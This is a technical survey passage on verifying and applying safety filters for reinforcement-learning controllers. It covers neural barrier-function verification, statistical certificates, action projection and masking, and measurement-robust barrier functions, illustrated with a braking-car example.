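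### Enumerating the pieces of a ReLU network

A network made of ReLU neurons can also be handled exactly. Each neuron is either on or off, and wherever the pattern of on and off stays the same, h is a linear function. The state space therefore divides into pieces with flat sides. A network with 24 neurons has up to 17 million patterns, but only the pieces that contain part of the boundary h = 0 matter, because the system cannot leave the set without crossing the boundary. Ren and colleagues find these pieces as follows:

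1. Take one state where h is positive and one where it is negative, and keep halving the line between them until it closes in on the boundary. This gives the first piece.
2. Find the sides of the piece that the boundary passes through, and add the neighbouring pieces beyond them.
3. Repeat step 2 until it finds nothing new. If the boundary is connected, the list is then complete.
4. In each piece, h has a constant gradient w. Check that w·f(s) is at least 0 at every boundary state in the piece, where f(s) is the rate of change of the state, so that the system never moves outwards.

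Where two pieces meet, h has a kink and therefore no gradient. Some earlier verifiers assigned one there, which Ren and colleagues criticise as not rigorous. They prove that checking each of these pieces with its own gradient is both necessary and sufficient. A violation in a single piece therefore shows that the barrier function is wrong, whereas a failed linear bound may only mean that the bound was too loose.

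An earlier exact method also had to check every combination of the pieces that meet at a point, or 1,023 when ten pieces meet. It ran out of memory on six of the 24 networks.

The systems in these tests have no control input, so the method suits a fixed backup policy, whose actions can be part of f. A safety filter that chooses between actions needs the version of the condition that Vertovec and colleagues verify, which only has to hold for one permitted control.

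### Mixed-integer programming and retraining

In *Verifiable Safety Q-Filters via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Multiplicative Q-Networks*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2025) learn a function Q(s, a) of the state and the action. Q supplies φ directly, and an action is acceptable if Q is at most 0 (the paper uses the opposite sign). The filter doesn't need a model to predict the next state during operation, but verifying it still requires one.

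The conditions are close to the two that define a safety function, and they must hold for every state-action pair that Q accepts. To check this, Li and colleagues use mixed-integer programming, a form of optimization in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. Each neuron that could be on or off is represented by an unknown that is 1 or 0, so that the rest of its behaviour can be written as linear inequalities. The solver searches for an accepted pair that violates a condition. If no such pair exists, the function is verified.

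It is hard for a solver to check that the next state has an accepted action, because it would have to examine all the actions there. Li and colleagues therefore train a second network to propose a candidate. If Q accepts the candidate, an accepted action exists. If Q rejects it, an accepted action that the network did not propose may still exist, so this step can reject a correct function but cannot approve a wrong one.

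A pair that violates a condition is called a counterexample. In counterexample-guided retraining, the program corrects the network at the counterexamples and then searches for new ones. Li and colleagues use a quick, approximate search for most rounds and save the slower solver for the end. Every new version of the network needs a complete verification, because changing the weights to correct one state can alter the values at any other state. The process is not guaranteed to finish.

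Retraining can also produce a useless result, because a network that rejects everything has no counterexamples. This happened to the ordinary networks that Li and colleagues used for comparison. After retraining, two of the four accepted nothing and the other two accepted very little. After the final verification, all four safe sets were empty.

Li and colleagues' own design has one branch for the state and another for the state and action together, and multiplies their outputs. This resembles the true value function, in which the effect of an action depends on the state through a product. Before retraining, the networks for all four tasks classified some states inside the hazards as safe. After retraining, all four passed verification with a usable safe set, although the final verification stage shrank it by 10 to 33 per cent.

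### How far verification reaches

The table compares results from the three papers. The times from Ren and colleagues are presumably in seconds, and Li and colleagues give none.

| Source | State variables | Neurons in each hidden layer | Regions or pieces | Time | Result | Older method on the same network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertovec and colleagues | 2 to 4 | 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 s | Verified | 635 s |
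| | 2 to 4 | 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 s | Verified | Timed out |
| | 2 to 4 | 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | Verified | Timed out |
| | 2 to 4 | 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | Verified | No comparison |
| Ren and colleagues | 2 | 64, 64 | 206 | 216 | Verified | 283 |
| | 3 | 96, 96 | 15,558 | 19,686 | Verified | Out of memory |
| | 4 | 48 | 8,762 | 9,993 | Verified | Out of memory |
| | 6 | 20 | 7,087 | 19,842 | Verified | Out of memory |
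| | 6 | 12, 12 | 7,728 | 31,113 | Found wrong | Out of memory |
| Li and colleagues | 3 to 6, including the action | 32, 32 in each branch | – | – | Verified after retraining | Safe set empty |

Networks of several hundred neurons can now be verified when there are few state variables, but the number of variables is a greater obstacle than the number of neurons. In the tests by Ren and colleagues, a network with 128 neurons had 206 boundary pieces in two dimensions and 2,069 in three. In six dimensions, a network with only 24 neurons had 7,728 pieces, and listing them took almost all of the test's 31,113 seconds. Branch-and-bound has a similar problem. Halving the width of a region in every direction produces 4 parts in two dimensions and 1,024 in ten, although the program only has to do this where the bounds are too loose.

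Learning therefore avoids the growth in computation with dimension when finding the safety function, but much of that growth returns when verifying it. None of these verified functions has more than six state variables. Yun and colleagues could handle ten because their method checks only the current state.

All three papers also assume that the model is exact. For the verification to cover a real car, the conditions would have to hold for every disturbance in the disturbance set. If the disturbance enters the model linearly, this adds a worst-case term to the barrier condition, and a function verified without that term may not satisfy the condition with it.

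### Certificates from random tests

For larger systems, researchers often replace the proof with a statistical certificate. They draw N states at random from those the network classifies as safe and simulate the learned policy from each. If k runs fail, they can claim with confidence 1 − β that the share of failing states is at most ε. The confidence comes from the same binomial sum that bounded the coverage of a conformant model, with k + 1 replacing d, the number of unknowns.

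If too many runs fail, one can raise the threshold for counting a state as safe from 0 to some δ > 0 and test the resulting smaller set. Choosing δ from the same data used to test the set requires a stricter calculation.

Feng and colleagues use ε = 0.01 and β = 10⁻¹⁰, which requires about 2,300 simulated runs if none of them fails. The formula does not include the number of state variables, so a system with 80 variables needs no more runs than one with two. This is the main advantage of sampling over the verification methods above.

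The figure of 10⁻¹⁰ is the probability that unlucky sampling made the certificate wrong. Even if the certificate is correct, it allows one state in a hundred to end in failure. With 100,000 runs, about 800 could fail and the claim would remain valid.

The certificate also applies to states drawn at random, while the agent's policy determines which states the system visits. For example, the faulty patch in the car's barrier function makes up about 0.03 per cent of the states that the network approves, so the claim that at most 1 per cent of them fail is true. But a policy that has learned to drive through the patch could still crash every time.

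A simulation can also miss the worst disturbance the model allows, which a proof covers. The simulation has to use a particular disturbance, and if a learned network supplies it, as in the training method of Feng and colleagues, it may be weaker than the worst case.

### Eighty state variables without a proof

Feng and colleagues tested their learned value functions on systems with far too many variables to solve on a grid. Their largest benchmark, for which the correct answer is known, has 40 or 80 state variables, and the controller can steer all but one of them. Of the states that should fail, the network wrongly classified 2.3 per cent as successful with 40 variables and 2.1 per cent with 80. DeepReachMPC, an older neural method, did about as well, at 2.6 and 2.1 per cent. A method based on adversarial reinforcement learning misclassified 23 and 26 per cent.

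The error barely changed when the number of variables doubled, which is encouraging, but the correct answer is known only because the system splits into simple parts. An engineer could therefore also have solved the problem by decomposing it. The result is weak evidence of how large the error would be for an 80-variable robot whose joints all affect one another.

A harder test has two cars that approach each other through a bottleneck next to a stranded vehicle. One of them must give way early, and both must reach their goals within 8 seconds. From starting states that the designers chose to be safe, the new method failed in 286 of 100,000 runs, or about one in 350. At that rate, a pair of cars that met in this way ten times a day would fail about once every five weeks. The entire set of starting states still received the certificate, because this rate is well below the 1 per cent that it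 allows. DeepReachMPC succeeded in only 2.5 per cent of runs, and the reinforcement learning method in 3.5 per cent.

The third benchmark is a quadrotor with 13 state variables that has to fly through a gate. It has no realistic chance of success from most random starting states, and the learned policy succeeded from only 4.8 per cent of them. The network classified 0.14 per cent of the failing states as safe. Since failing states make up about 95 per cent of the total and the network classified only 3.7 per cent of all states as safe, roughly one in 28 of the states classified as safe leads to a failure. Raising the threshold slightly removes many of these errors, and 3.65 per cent of the state space was certified. Neither of the other methods produced a set that could be certified.

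### Racing from images

Feng and colleagues also trained a value function for a small racing car, using a black-and-white image of the track from above as input. The image has 128 × 128 pixels, so with the car's speed, steering angle and a few other quantities, the network has more than 16,000 inputs. Although the network has to work on different tracks, the underlying system has far fewer than 16,000 independent variables. On a given track, the car's position and heading determine the whole image, apart from a zoom that depends on speed.

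The network trained on 20 simulated tracks in about an hour. In 50 test runs of 40 seconds each, the filtered car averaged more than 9 m/s and had no collisions, either on familiar tracks or on three new ones. Without the filter, the same deliberately poor controller crashed in 56 per cent of runs on the familiar tracks and 48 per cent on the new ones. The filter clearly reduced collisions, but 50 runs without a collision, or 33 minutes of driving in total, rule out only collision rates above about 6 per cent per run, at 95 per cent confidence.

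A physical model car then completed ten laps of an unfamiliar track without a collision, at an average of 1.07 m/s, although the control signals arrived about 50 milliseconds late. Without the filter, it collided three times on the first lap. A motion-capture system measured the car's position, and a laptop, rather than a camera, produced the image from a map recorded on an earlier lap. The trial therefore tested the value function and the crude model of the car's motion, but not the effect of camera errors.

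### Latent safety filters

Some hazards, such as a robot spilling the contents of a bag, are hard to express in positions and speeds. A latent safety filter instead learns its safety function from camera images. It relies on a world model, a network that compresses each image into a short list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts how an action will change that state. A classifier trained on labelled images supplies the safety margin, and the filter then learns the value function in the latent space with the usual reachability equation.

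This makes the method applicable where nobody could write down a model or a safe set, but it also removes most of what a proof needs. One could try to verify the learned networks with linear bounds or mixed-integer programming, but success would show only that the system is safe if the world model's predictions are correct. A guarantee about the real robot would require a bound on the prediction error for every image that could occur, as a disturbance set provides for a physical model, and a proof that the classifier never mistakes an unsafe image for a safe one.

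Trials can measure how often such a filter fails in the scenes tested, but a new object or different lighting may change the rate. More data of the same kind does not help if the images lack the necessary information. If an open bag and a closed one look the same from the camera's position, they have the same latent state, and no function of that state can be correct for both.

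## Connecting the safety function to the learner

When the safety function φ returns 0, the system still needs an action to execute, and the agent still has to learn from the result. How engineers arrange this affects the computing time per step and how well the agent eventually performs.

Suppose the car is again travelling at 20 m/s, now with a gap of 35 m. Its acceleration can range from −6 to +2 m/s², where negative values mean braking. At this gap φ accepts only braking of 1 m/s² or more, but the policy outputs an acceleration of 2 m/s².

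### Replacing, projecting and masking

Krasowski and colleagues sort the existing methods into three groups. In action replacement, the system executes

a if φ(s, a) = 1, and ψ(s) otherwise,

where ψ(s) is a verified action that need not resemble the proposal. It can be the first step of a failsafe manoeuvre, here full braking, or a random choice among the verified actions. With a failsafe manoeuvre, the program evaluates φ once and needs only one verified action, so the cost does not depend on how many actions there are.

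Action projection executes the verified action closest to the proposal:

argmin over a′ of ‖a′ − a‖², subject to φ(s, a′) = 1.

The car would brake at 1 m/s². The solver needs constraints it can search, such as a barrier condition, so a yes or no from φ is not enough here. If the constraints are linear in the action, the problem is again a quadratic program, and it must have a solution at every step.

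In action masking, the policy can choose only among verified actions. If the actions form a finite list and π(a|s) is the probability that the policy picks a in state s, the masked policy is

π′(a|s) = φ(s, a) π(a|s) / Σ φ(s, b) π(b|s),

where the sum runs over all actions b. If the policy gives gentle braking a probability of 15 per cent and full braking 5 per cent, and φ rejects everything else, the masked probabilities are 75 and 25 per cent. The program has to evaluate φ for every action. A car with 21 accelerations and 21 steering angles has 441 combinations, and at 1 ms per check they would take 0.44 s, far longer than the 0.1 s between decisions.

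Continuous actions can't be checked one by one, so the program needs the whole set of verified actions as a geometric shape. The mask that Krasowski and colleagues propose scales the full range of actions down to the verified range, but both ranges must be boxes with the same centre. The car's full range is centred on −2 m/s², so the mask can use only the range from −3 to −1 m/s² and rules out full braking, although φ accepts it. When the gap is below 34.7 m, the mask leaves no action available.

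Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, study a more flexible version called the ray mask. It executes

c + (r′/r)(a − c),

where c is the centre of the verified set, and r and r′ are the distances from c, in the direction of a, to the edges of the full range and the verified set. The table shows how hard the car brakes under each method, in m/s².

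| Proposal | Failsafe replacement | Random replacement | Projection | Box mask | Ray mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate at 2 | 6 | 1 to 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hold speed | 6 | 1 to 6 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Brake at 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Brake at 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 6 |

Projection changes a rejected action as little as possible, so it leaves the car with almost no room to spare. After 0.1 s of braking at 1 m/s², the car has about 4 mm more than it needs to stop, and from then on φ accepts almost nothing except full braking. After 0.1 s of failsafe braking, the car would have 1.7 m to spare. In experiments by Krasowski and colleagues, a few projections in a row likewise left very few verified actions.

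### The first benchmark

Krasowski and colleagues also ran the first experimental comparison of all three methods. The tasks were to balance a pendulum and to hold a simulated quadrotor, which could move only in a vertical plane, at a fixed point despite random disturbances. The methods used the same invariant set to check whether actions were safe, so they differed only in how they used the result. The replacement method chose substitute actions at random. The team trained five algorithms (TD3, SAC, DQN and two versions of PPO) with ten random seeds each.

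No run with a filter violated the safety requirements. On the quadrotor, the unfiltered algorithms still violated them occasionally after converging. Replacement earned the most reward on average and needed far fewer interventions than projection. Masking continuous actions worked well on the pendulum but gave mixed results on the quadrotor. With projection, small numerical errors sometimes left the solver without a solution, so the program had to fall back on an earlier solution or a failsafe controller.

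The comparison also covered what the agent should learn from an intervention. The training data can record either the action the policy proposed or the one the system executed. Recording the executed action helped projection but harmed replacement. The harm was clearest with PPO, which assumes that its data come from its current policy. The best option for both methods was to record the proposed action and subtract a constant penalty from the reward whenever φ rejected it. With this penalty, the filtered agents earned more reward on average than the unfiltered ones.

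Both tasks reward the agent for staying near a point in the middle of the safe set, so an agent that avoids interventions already does most of what the task rewards. The ranking might change in a task where the best route runs along the edge of the safe set. Which substitute works best is also unclear. Krasowski and colleagues found failsafe replacement with a penalty among the best methods but suspect that random substitutes may outperform it, while a study of energy systems that they cite found the opposite.

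### Action aliasing

The table shows one reason agents learn poorly with projection. Whether the policy proposes accelerating at 2 m/s² or holding speed, the car brakes at 1 m/s² and the agent receives the same reward. Projection maps many unsafe actions to the same safe one, so the agent cannot tell them apart. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing.

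This matters because many algorithms train a second network, the critic, to estimate the total reward that will follow each action. They then adjust the policy in the direction that raises the estimate. Suppose the best action for the car is to brake at 3 m/s². A perfect critic gives every proposal between +2 and −1 the same value, so its slope there is zero, and a policy that proposes +2 gets no signal to brake. Real critics are imperfect and rarely exactly flat, which may help.

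The critic has this problem if the filter counts as part of the environment. An engineer can also make the filter the last layer of the policy, as Yun and colleagues did with their projection layer. The critic then sees only executed actions, and training has to calculate how each proposal affects the executed action. By the chain rule,

change in value per change in proposal = (change in value per change in executed action) × (change in executed action per change in proposal).

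For a rejected proposal in the car, the last factor is zero, so the signal disappears however good the critic is. With several controls, the signal disappears only in the direction in which the filter moves the action. It may still get through in other directions, such as steering.

Markgraf and colleagues prove that the best achievable return is the same whether the filter is in the environment or in the policy. For one common family of algorithms, whose critic evaluates states rather than actions, even the training updates are identical. They tested A2C, which belongs to this family, and TD3, which is sensitive to where the filter is placed, on a pendulum, a quadrotor, a home energy system and a navigation task with obstacles. With TD3, putting the filter in the environment worked clearly better on all tasks except the pendulum. Several runs with the filter in the policy never converged.

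The usual remedy is a penalty that grows with the size of the correction, w‖a − a′‖², where a is the proposed action and a′ the executed one. With w = 0.1, the penalty is 0.9 for proposing to accelerate at 2 m/s² but only 0.1 for proposing to hold speed, so the critic is no longer flat. If the filter is in the policy, a penalty in the reward does not restore the missing factor. Markgraf and colleagues instead trained a second critic that predicts future penalties directly from the proposals. They also tried an older remedy, adding the size of the correction to the training loss. On every task, at least one of these versions matched or outperformed a penalized filter in the environment. But training took 3 to 12 times as long because it required differentiating through the optimization at every step.

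The ray mask avoids the problem in another way. If the car's policy changes its proposal from +2 to +1, the executed braking changes by about 0.45 m/s², so the signal becomes weaker but does not vanish. However, the mask also changes safe actions, for example by increasing braking from 2 m/s² to 2.8. Walter and colleagues therefore propose a curved version that leaves most safe actions almost unchanged. Computing the mask takes one linear program if the verified set is known. If that set must be derived from the safe states, finding the centre also requires solving a larger problem. Projection needs one quadratic program in either case.

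### When filtering does not lower the best return

These difficulties concern how easily an agent learns. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfect filter does not lower the best return that any agent could achieve. A perfect filter allows any action after which the system can certainly stay safe forever, and replaces every other action with a safe one.

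Whatever the agent proposes, the system executes a safe action, so a filtered agent cannot do better than the best safe policy. It can match that policy by proposing the same actions, which the filter will let through. The best return with the filter therefore equals the best return of any safe policy, whichever safe actions the filter substitutes.

The theorem requires that every episode start in the largest possible control-invariant set, that the environment and the filter not change over time, and that the same filter stay in place after training. The learning algorithm must also find a nearly optimal policy, which Markgraf and colleagues note is rare with continuous states and actions. The comparison is with the best safe policy, so a car that risks a crash might still arrive sooner.

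No practical safety function φ is perfect, since each rejects some safe actions. The two steps still work with "verified" in place of "safe", but they then show only that the filtered agent can match the best policy restricted to verified actions. Any loss in the best achievable return therefore comes from φ rejecting safe actions.

Oh and colleagues tested two approximate filters on a simulated robot car in the benchmark Safety Gymnasium. The car had to either reach a goal among pillars or drive quickly around a circle inside a square wall. One filter simulated a learned backup policy until the car stopped, and it had no violations in five runs of each task. The other relied on a learned value function and allowed some violations, though fewer than the two unfiltered methods used for comparison. Agents trained with either filter earned at least as much reward as those trained without one.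 On the circle task, the simulating filter also made learning much faster. Driving fast near the wall earns more reward in that task but often ends in a crash, and the filter kept the agent from wasting attempts this way.

### What conservatism costs

Suppose the car has to stop right in front of the obstacle as soon as possible. Its brakes deliver 8 m/s², but φ relies on only 4 m/s². From 20 m/s, the car then has to start braking 50 m away instead of 25 m, and it arrives 1.25 s later. This delay is small for one stop, but training cannot remove it.

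A conservative safety filter can also deprive the agent of practice. In *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning with Reduced Conservativeness*, Hadjiloizou, Welle and colleagues (2026) flew a small quadrotor through a narrowing artificial canyon, where air reflected from the walls pushed it around. A neural network proposed actions, and a filter checked them using zonotopes. Whenever the filter rejected an action, a conventional controller took over and the network skipped that training step.

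The team made five flights with fixed bounds, where the filter assumed the worst disturbance throughout, and five with learned bounds, where it continually predicted the range of disturbances from recent measurements. Inside the canyon, the filter accepted 25.0 per cent of the network's actions with the fixed bounds and 63.1 per cent with the learned ones.

Part of this difference may come from the network, which got more training with the learned bounds and so may also have proposed better actions. The extra freedom also weakened the guarantee, because the learned range covers only three standard deviations on either side of the mean. Hadjiloizou and colleagues state that the method cannot handle someone suddenly pushing the drone.

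The study also does not show that the drone flew better. The network was learning to imitate the conventional controller, and the team left performance gains to future work. The drone got through the canyon even with the fixed bounds, because the conventional controller did most of the flying in the narrow part. An overly conservative filter can therefore hide how little the agent has learned.

### Would a safe agent just stand still?

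Krasowski and colleagues warn that if φ is too conservative, the agent will do only trivially safe things, such as standing at the side of the road forever. Such an agent would commit no violations, so an absence of violations does not show that φ avoids this problem.

The braking car has no such problem. Accelerating from a standstill at 2 m/s² for 0.1 s and then stopping takes 1.3 cm, so φ lets the car set off whenever the gap is larger than that. With only 4 m/s² of guaranteed braking, the distance is 1.5 cm. The car may have to approach slowly, but it can get arbitrarily close. If the reward is for arriving, standing still earns nothing, and φ does not make it more attractive. In the goal task of Oh and colleagues, which rewarded getting closer to the goal, the filtered agents did as well as the unfiltered ones.

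The objection is correct if the model allows so many possibilities that φ can verify almost no movement. Suppose an obstacle could appear at any moment 2 m in front of the car. Even if the brakes deliver 6 m/s², φ would then limit the car to 4.3 m/s, or about 16 km/h. If the obstacle could appear directly in front of the bumper, the car could never move, whatever the reward. As with other road users, the engineer would need a more restrictive model or a weaker safety requirement.

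A penalty for interventions can also teach an agent to stand still, because a stationary car never triggers an intervention. Suppose arriving earns 10 points, but a partly trained policy makes 20 rejected proposals during the trip and loses 0.9 points for each. The trip scores −8, while standing still scores 0. Markgraf and colleagues found milder versions of this conflict. A large penalty weight sometimes made performance on the pendulum much worse, and in the navigation task, where the shortest path runs close to obstacles, every remedy slightly lowered the return of A2C. The designer can reduce or remove the penalty without making the car less safe, because the filter still blocks every unverified action.

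## Making safety decisions from an uncertain state estimate

The filters described so far evaluate the safety function φ at the true state. A real system has only an estimate of that state, which its perception module computes from cameras and other sensors. If the estimate is wrong, the filter can allow an action that causes a crash, even when φ is correct.

Suppose the car's sensors can be off by up to 1 m for the gap and 0.5 m/s for the speed. If they measure 36.0 m and 20 m/s, φ accepts the acceleration of 2 m/s² for 0.1 s. But if the gap is really 35.0 m and the speed 20.5 m/s, the car hits the obstacle at 5.8 m/s even if it then brakes fully.

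### Checking every state the measurement allows

The remedy is to accept an action only if it is safe in every state that could have produced the measurement. If S(y) is the set of states consistent with a measurement y, the filter accepts action a only if

φ(s, a) = 1 for every s in S(y).

For the braking car, the worst state in this set is the one with the shortest gap and the highest speed. At 20.5 m/s, the car covers 2.06 m during the step and reaches 20.7 m/s. The measured gap must therefore be at least

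1 + 2.06 + 20.7²/12 = 38.8 m.

| Measurement error | Gap needed if the brakes deliver at least 6 m/s² | Gap needed if they deliver at least 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.0 m | 53.0 m |
| Gap off by up to 1 m | 37.0 m | 54.0 m |
| Speed off by up to 0.5 m/s | 37.8 m | 55.6 m |
| Both | 38.8 m | 56.6 m |

A 1 m error in the gap always requires 1 m of extra distance. The extra distance required by the speed error depends on the brakes and on the speed itself, and at 40 m/s it rises from 1.8 m to 3.4 m. Both are small compared with the 17 m required by uncertainty about the brakes.

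The loss can be twice as large when the sensors err on the cautious side. If the true speed is 20 m/s but the sensors report 20.5 m/s, the filter has to allow for 21 m/s. If they also underestimate the gap by 1 m, the filter subtracts another metre. It then accepts the acceleration only if the true gap is at least 41.6 m, about 5.5 m more than with perfect sensors.

### Combining measurements over time

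A filter that checks each measurement separately can be left without a verified action, even if its earlier decisions were all correct. Suppose the sensors report 38.8 m and 20 m/s, the filter accepts the acceleration, and the true state is the worst one consistent with those readings. After 0.1 s the car is 35.7 m from the obstacle at 20.7 m/s, and full braking will just stop it in time. If the sensors now report 34.7 m and 21.2 m/s, the car might be only 33.7 m away at 21.7 m/s and need 39.2 m to stop, so the filter would reject every action, including full braking.

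The system can safely follow its stored plan, because the first check covered braking from every state in the original set. Another solution is to keep a set of possible states and update it at every step:

1. Start with a set that contains the true state.
2. Compute the reachable set after the executed action, over every disturbance.
3. Remove the states that the new measurement rules out.

In the example, the first measurement and the acceleration imply a gap between 35.7 and 37.8 m and a speed between 19.7 and 20.7 m/s. The second measurement allows gaps from 33.7 to 35.7 m and speeds from 20.7 to 21.7 m/s. The only state consistent with both is a gap of 35.7 m at 20.7 m/s, where φ accepts full braking.

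Repeated measurements can also make the estimate more precise. If the car holds its speed and the sensors report 19.8 and then 20.6 m/s, the first reading allows speeds from 19.3 to 20.3 m/s and the second from 20.1 to 21.1 m/s, so the true speed must lie between 20.1 and 20.3 m/s. If the second reading were 21.0 m/s, no speed would fit both, which would prove that the error bound or the model is wrong. But repeating measurements does not narrow the range when the error is constant, as a badly mounted camera might cause, because the readings agree.

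### A barrier condition for uncertain states

Finding the worst state is harder for most systems than for the braking car. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (Dean, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) replaces this search with a margin computed from the estimate alone.

The ordinary barrier condition has the form p(s) + q(s)u ≥ 0, where u is the control, p = ∇h·f + α(h) collects everything that does not depend on it, and q = ∇h·g measures how strongly the control changes h. Let ŝ be the estimate and ε the largest possible distance between ŝ and the true state s. Suppose p and q have Lipschitz constants L_p and L_q, which limit how fast they change with the state. Then

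p(s) ≥ p(ŝ) − εL_p,

q(s)u ≥ q(ŝ)u − εL_q‖u‖,

where ‖u‖ is the length of the control vector. Adding the two lines shows that the barrier condition holds at the true state if

p(ŝ) + q(ŝ)u − ε(L_p + L_q‖u‖) ≥ 0.

A measurement-robust barrier function is a function h for which some control always satisfies the strict version of this inequality. The margin contains ‖u‖ because an error in q matters more when the control is strong.

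The term ‖u‖ also changes the type of optimization problem. The ordinary condition is linear in u, so it leads to a quadratic program. The new condition requires εL_q‖u‖ to be at most a linear function of u. This is called a second-order cone constraint because the points (t, u) with ‖u‖ ≤ t form a cone. The problem is still convex, and standard software can solve it. With a single control, ‖u‖ is the absolute value of u, and the constraint splits into two linear inequalities.

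Lipschitz constants make the condition easy to check but more conservative. For the car with γ = 10 per second, checking the worst state exactly again gives a required gap of 38.8 m. The Lipschitz version requires 43.7 m if the constants must hold for all speeds up to 40 m/s, because it assumes that h changes as steeply at 20 m/s as at 40 m/s. Using constants that hold only up to 20.5 m/s reduces the required gap to 40.1 m.

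Dean and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Segway that had to keep its pitch angle and pitch rate within limits. When they subtracted 0.2 from the measured angle (presumably in radians, so about 11 degrees), the Segway left the safe set with the ordinary filter but not with the robust one. In a second test, a model trained on 800 camera images estimated the position and the angle, and again only the robust filter kept the Segway safe.

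The theorem did not strictly apply to the second test. The estimate was off by up to 0.201 in the robust run, slightly more than the assumed 0.2. The researchers also estimated the Lipschitz constants from the steepest slopes between neighbouring grid points, which gives only a lower bound on the true constants.

### When no action is left

The robust condition may have no solution. If the control points in the most helpful direction, the terms that depend on it add up to

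‖u‖ (‖q(ŝ)‖ − εL_q).

If the bracket is positive, a strong enough control satisfies the condition. Otherwise, any nonzero control could do more harm than good, and the best choice is u = 0, which works only if p(ŝ) is at least εL_p. Dean and colleagues therefore require the error bound ε to be smaller than ‖q(ŝ)‖/L_q or p(ŝ)/L_p, whichever is larger. An engineer can use this limit as a specification for the perception module. If the specification refers to true states instead of estimates, the limit is half as large, for the same reason that a cautious sensor error doubled the loss for the car.

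This calculation allows the control to be arbitrarily strong, but real brakes are limited. At a measured speed of 20 m/s, with braking limited to 6 m/s² and the same sensor errors, the measured gap must be at least 36.0 m for even full braking to be verified as safe. The Lipschitz version with constants for speeds up to 40 m/s requires 41.1 m. If the measured gap is 40 m but the distance error bound is larger than 5 m, the car might be closer than the 35.0 m it needs to stop from 20.5 m/s, and no verified action remains. The car should still brake, but nobody can prove that it will stop in time. Dean and colleagues note that in practice designers often make the constraint soft, so the solver always returns an answer, though it may not be safe.

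When the state estimate is uncertain, there may be no action verified as safe for every possible state, even if each state has a safe action. Suppose the car is 30 m from an obstacle that blocks either the left or the right half of the road, and the camera cannot tell which. The car is too close to stop, and steering to either side is safe only if the obstacle is on the other side, so no single action is safe in both cases.

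Rober, Jia and How (2026), in *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, observed this indecision in filters that require one control to be safe for the whole set. Filters that subtract a margin at the estimate have other problems. A measurement-robust barrier function may not exist, even if an ordinary one does. Some related methods fix the margin's parameters, so the margin can be too small when the error grows. Setting the parameters very high makes the control fluctuate drastically in response to tiny changes in the state, according to *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (2025).

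Rober and colleagues propose a compromise that uses the worst value of p over the set but evaluates q only at the estimate. For the car, this leaves out less than 2 cm of the required gap. In general the omitted error can make an action unsafe, so a second calculation checks whether the chosen control has enough margin to cover it. If it does, the barrier condition holds at the true state. They also trained a network to choose the margin. The resulting filter was faster and less conservative but no longer guaranteed safety. With this network, a four-legged robot crossed an obstacle field despite position errors that had caused a collision when it used an ordinary barrier function.

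Backup policies can guarantee that a permitted control exists. In *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions*, van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues (2026) simulate the backup policy from the estimated state and surround the simulated path with an envelope that must contain the true path. The envelope has to allow for the backup policy also acting on estimates. If the whole envelope is safe, so is the true system, and the researchers prove that a control within the actuators' limits can always keep it safe. For the car, full braking is such a control whenever the measured gap is at least 36.0 m at 20 m/s. The proof assumes a known bound on the estimator's error and an exact model of the motion.

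### Inverse perception contracts

A single error bound for all situations has to be as large as the worst error anywhere. An inverse perception contract instead gives a set of possible true states for each estimate, whereas an ordinary perception contract gives the possible estimates for each true state. For example, if a camera's distance error is at most 5 per cent of the true distance, an estimate of 40 m means the true distance is between 38.1 and 42.1 m, while an estimate of 10 m means it is between about 9.5 and 10.5 m.

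Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, trained a small neural network to produce such sets for a quadcopter that had to find a landing pad with its camera. The network takes the quadcopter's state and the estimated position of the pad, and returns an ellipsoid that should contain the true position. Training penalizes ellipsoids that miss the true position. It also penalizes large ellipsoids, because one that filled the whole room would never miss but would be useless.

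The quadcopter was allowed to switch off its motors only inside a box 10 cm wide and 5 cm high on the pad. If the ellipsoid was small enough to fit in the box, the quadcopter flew to it and landed. Otherwise, it flew to the near edge of the ellipsoid, which should not take it into the pad, and measured again. It landed correctly in all 10 trials. A version that acted on its first estimate without measuring again failed in 9 of 10.

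The contract holds only with high probability and under the conditions of the training data. Most of the perception error came from a delay between the camera and the motion-capture system that tracked the quadcopter. With the delay used in training, the true position was outside the ellipsoid in 0.19 per cent of measurements. When Sun and colleagues increased the camera's image buffer from one to five, which lengthened the delay, the figure rose to 11.05 per cent. The quadcopter would not have detected this change, because the network does not receive the buffer size as an input. Dean's condition is also limited to static, bounded errors, and *ATOM-CBF* (2025) proposes an adaptive version for measurements unlike the training data.

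### Planning a route with better measurements

If the error bound depends on the state, a controller can reduce its uncertainty by choosing where to go. *VISION-SLS* (Leeman, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) plans a trajectory and its feedback controller together, so it can choose a detour with a clear view over a direct route with a poor one.

A pretrained vision network extracts features from each image, and a second network compresses them into a few numbers. Training brings these numbers as close as possible to a linear function of the state. A polynomial fitted to the remaining errors gives an error bound for each state.

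Near the planned trajectory, the controlled system is approximately linear, so each deviation is a sum of contributions from past disturbances and measurement errors. Adding up the largest possible size of each contribution gives the furthest the system could move towards an obstacle. The planned path must stay at least that far from the obstacle, plus an allowance for error in the linear approximation. As long as the bounds hold, every possible trajectory stays within a tube around the path. The optimizer can narrow this tube by changing the path or the feedback.

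In one simulation, a car had to cross a car park under a camera whose view of the middle was almost completely blocked. The planner took the car around the blocked area. Of 750 runs, 1.6 per cent violated a constraint, compared with 6.5 per cent for a planner that assumed perfect measurements and 55.9 per cent for one that sought better measurements but kept no safety margin.

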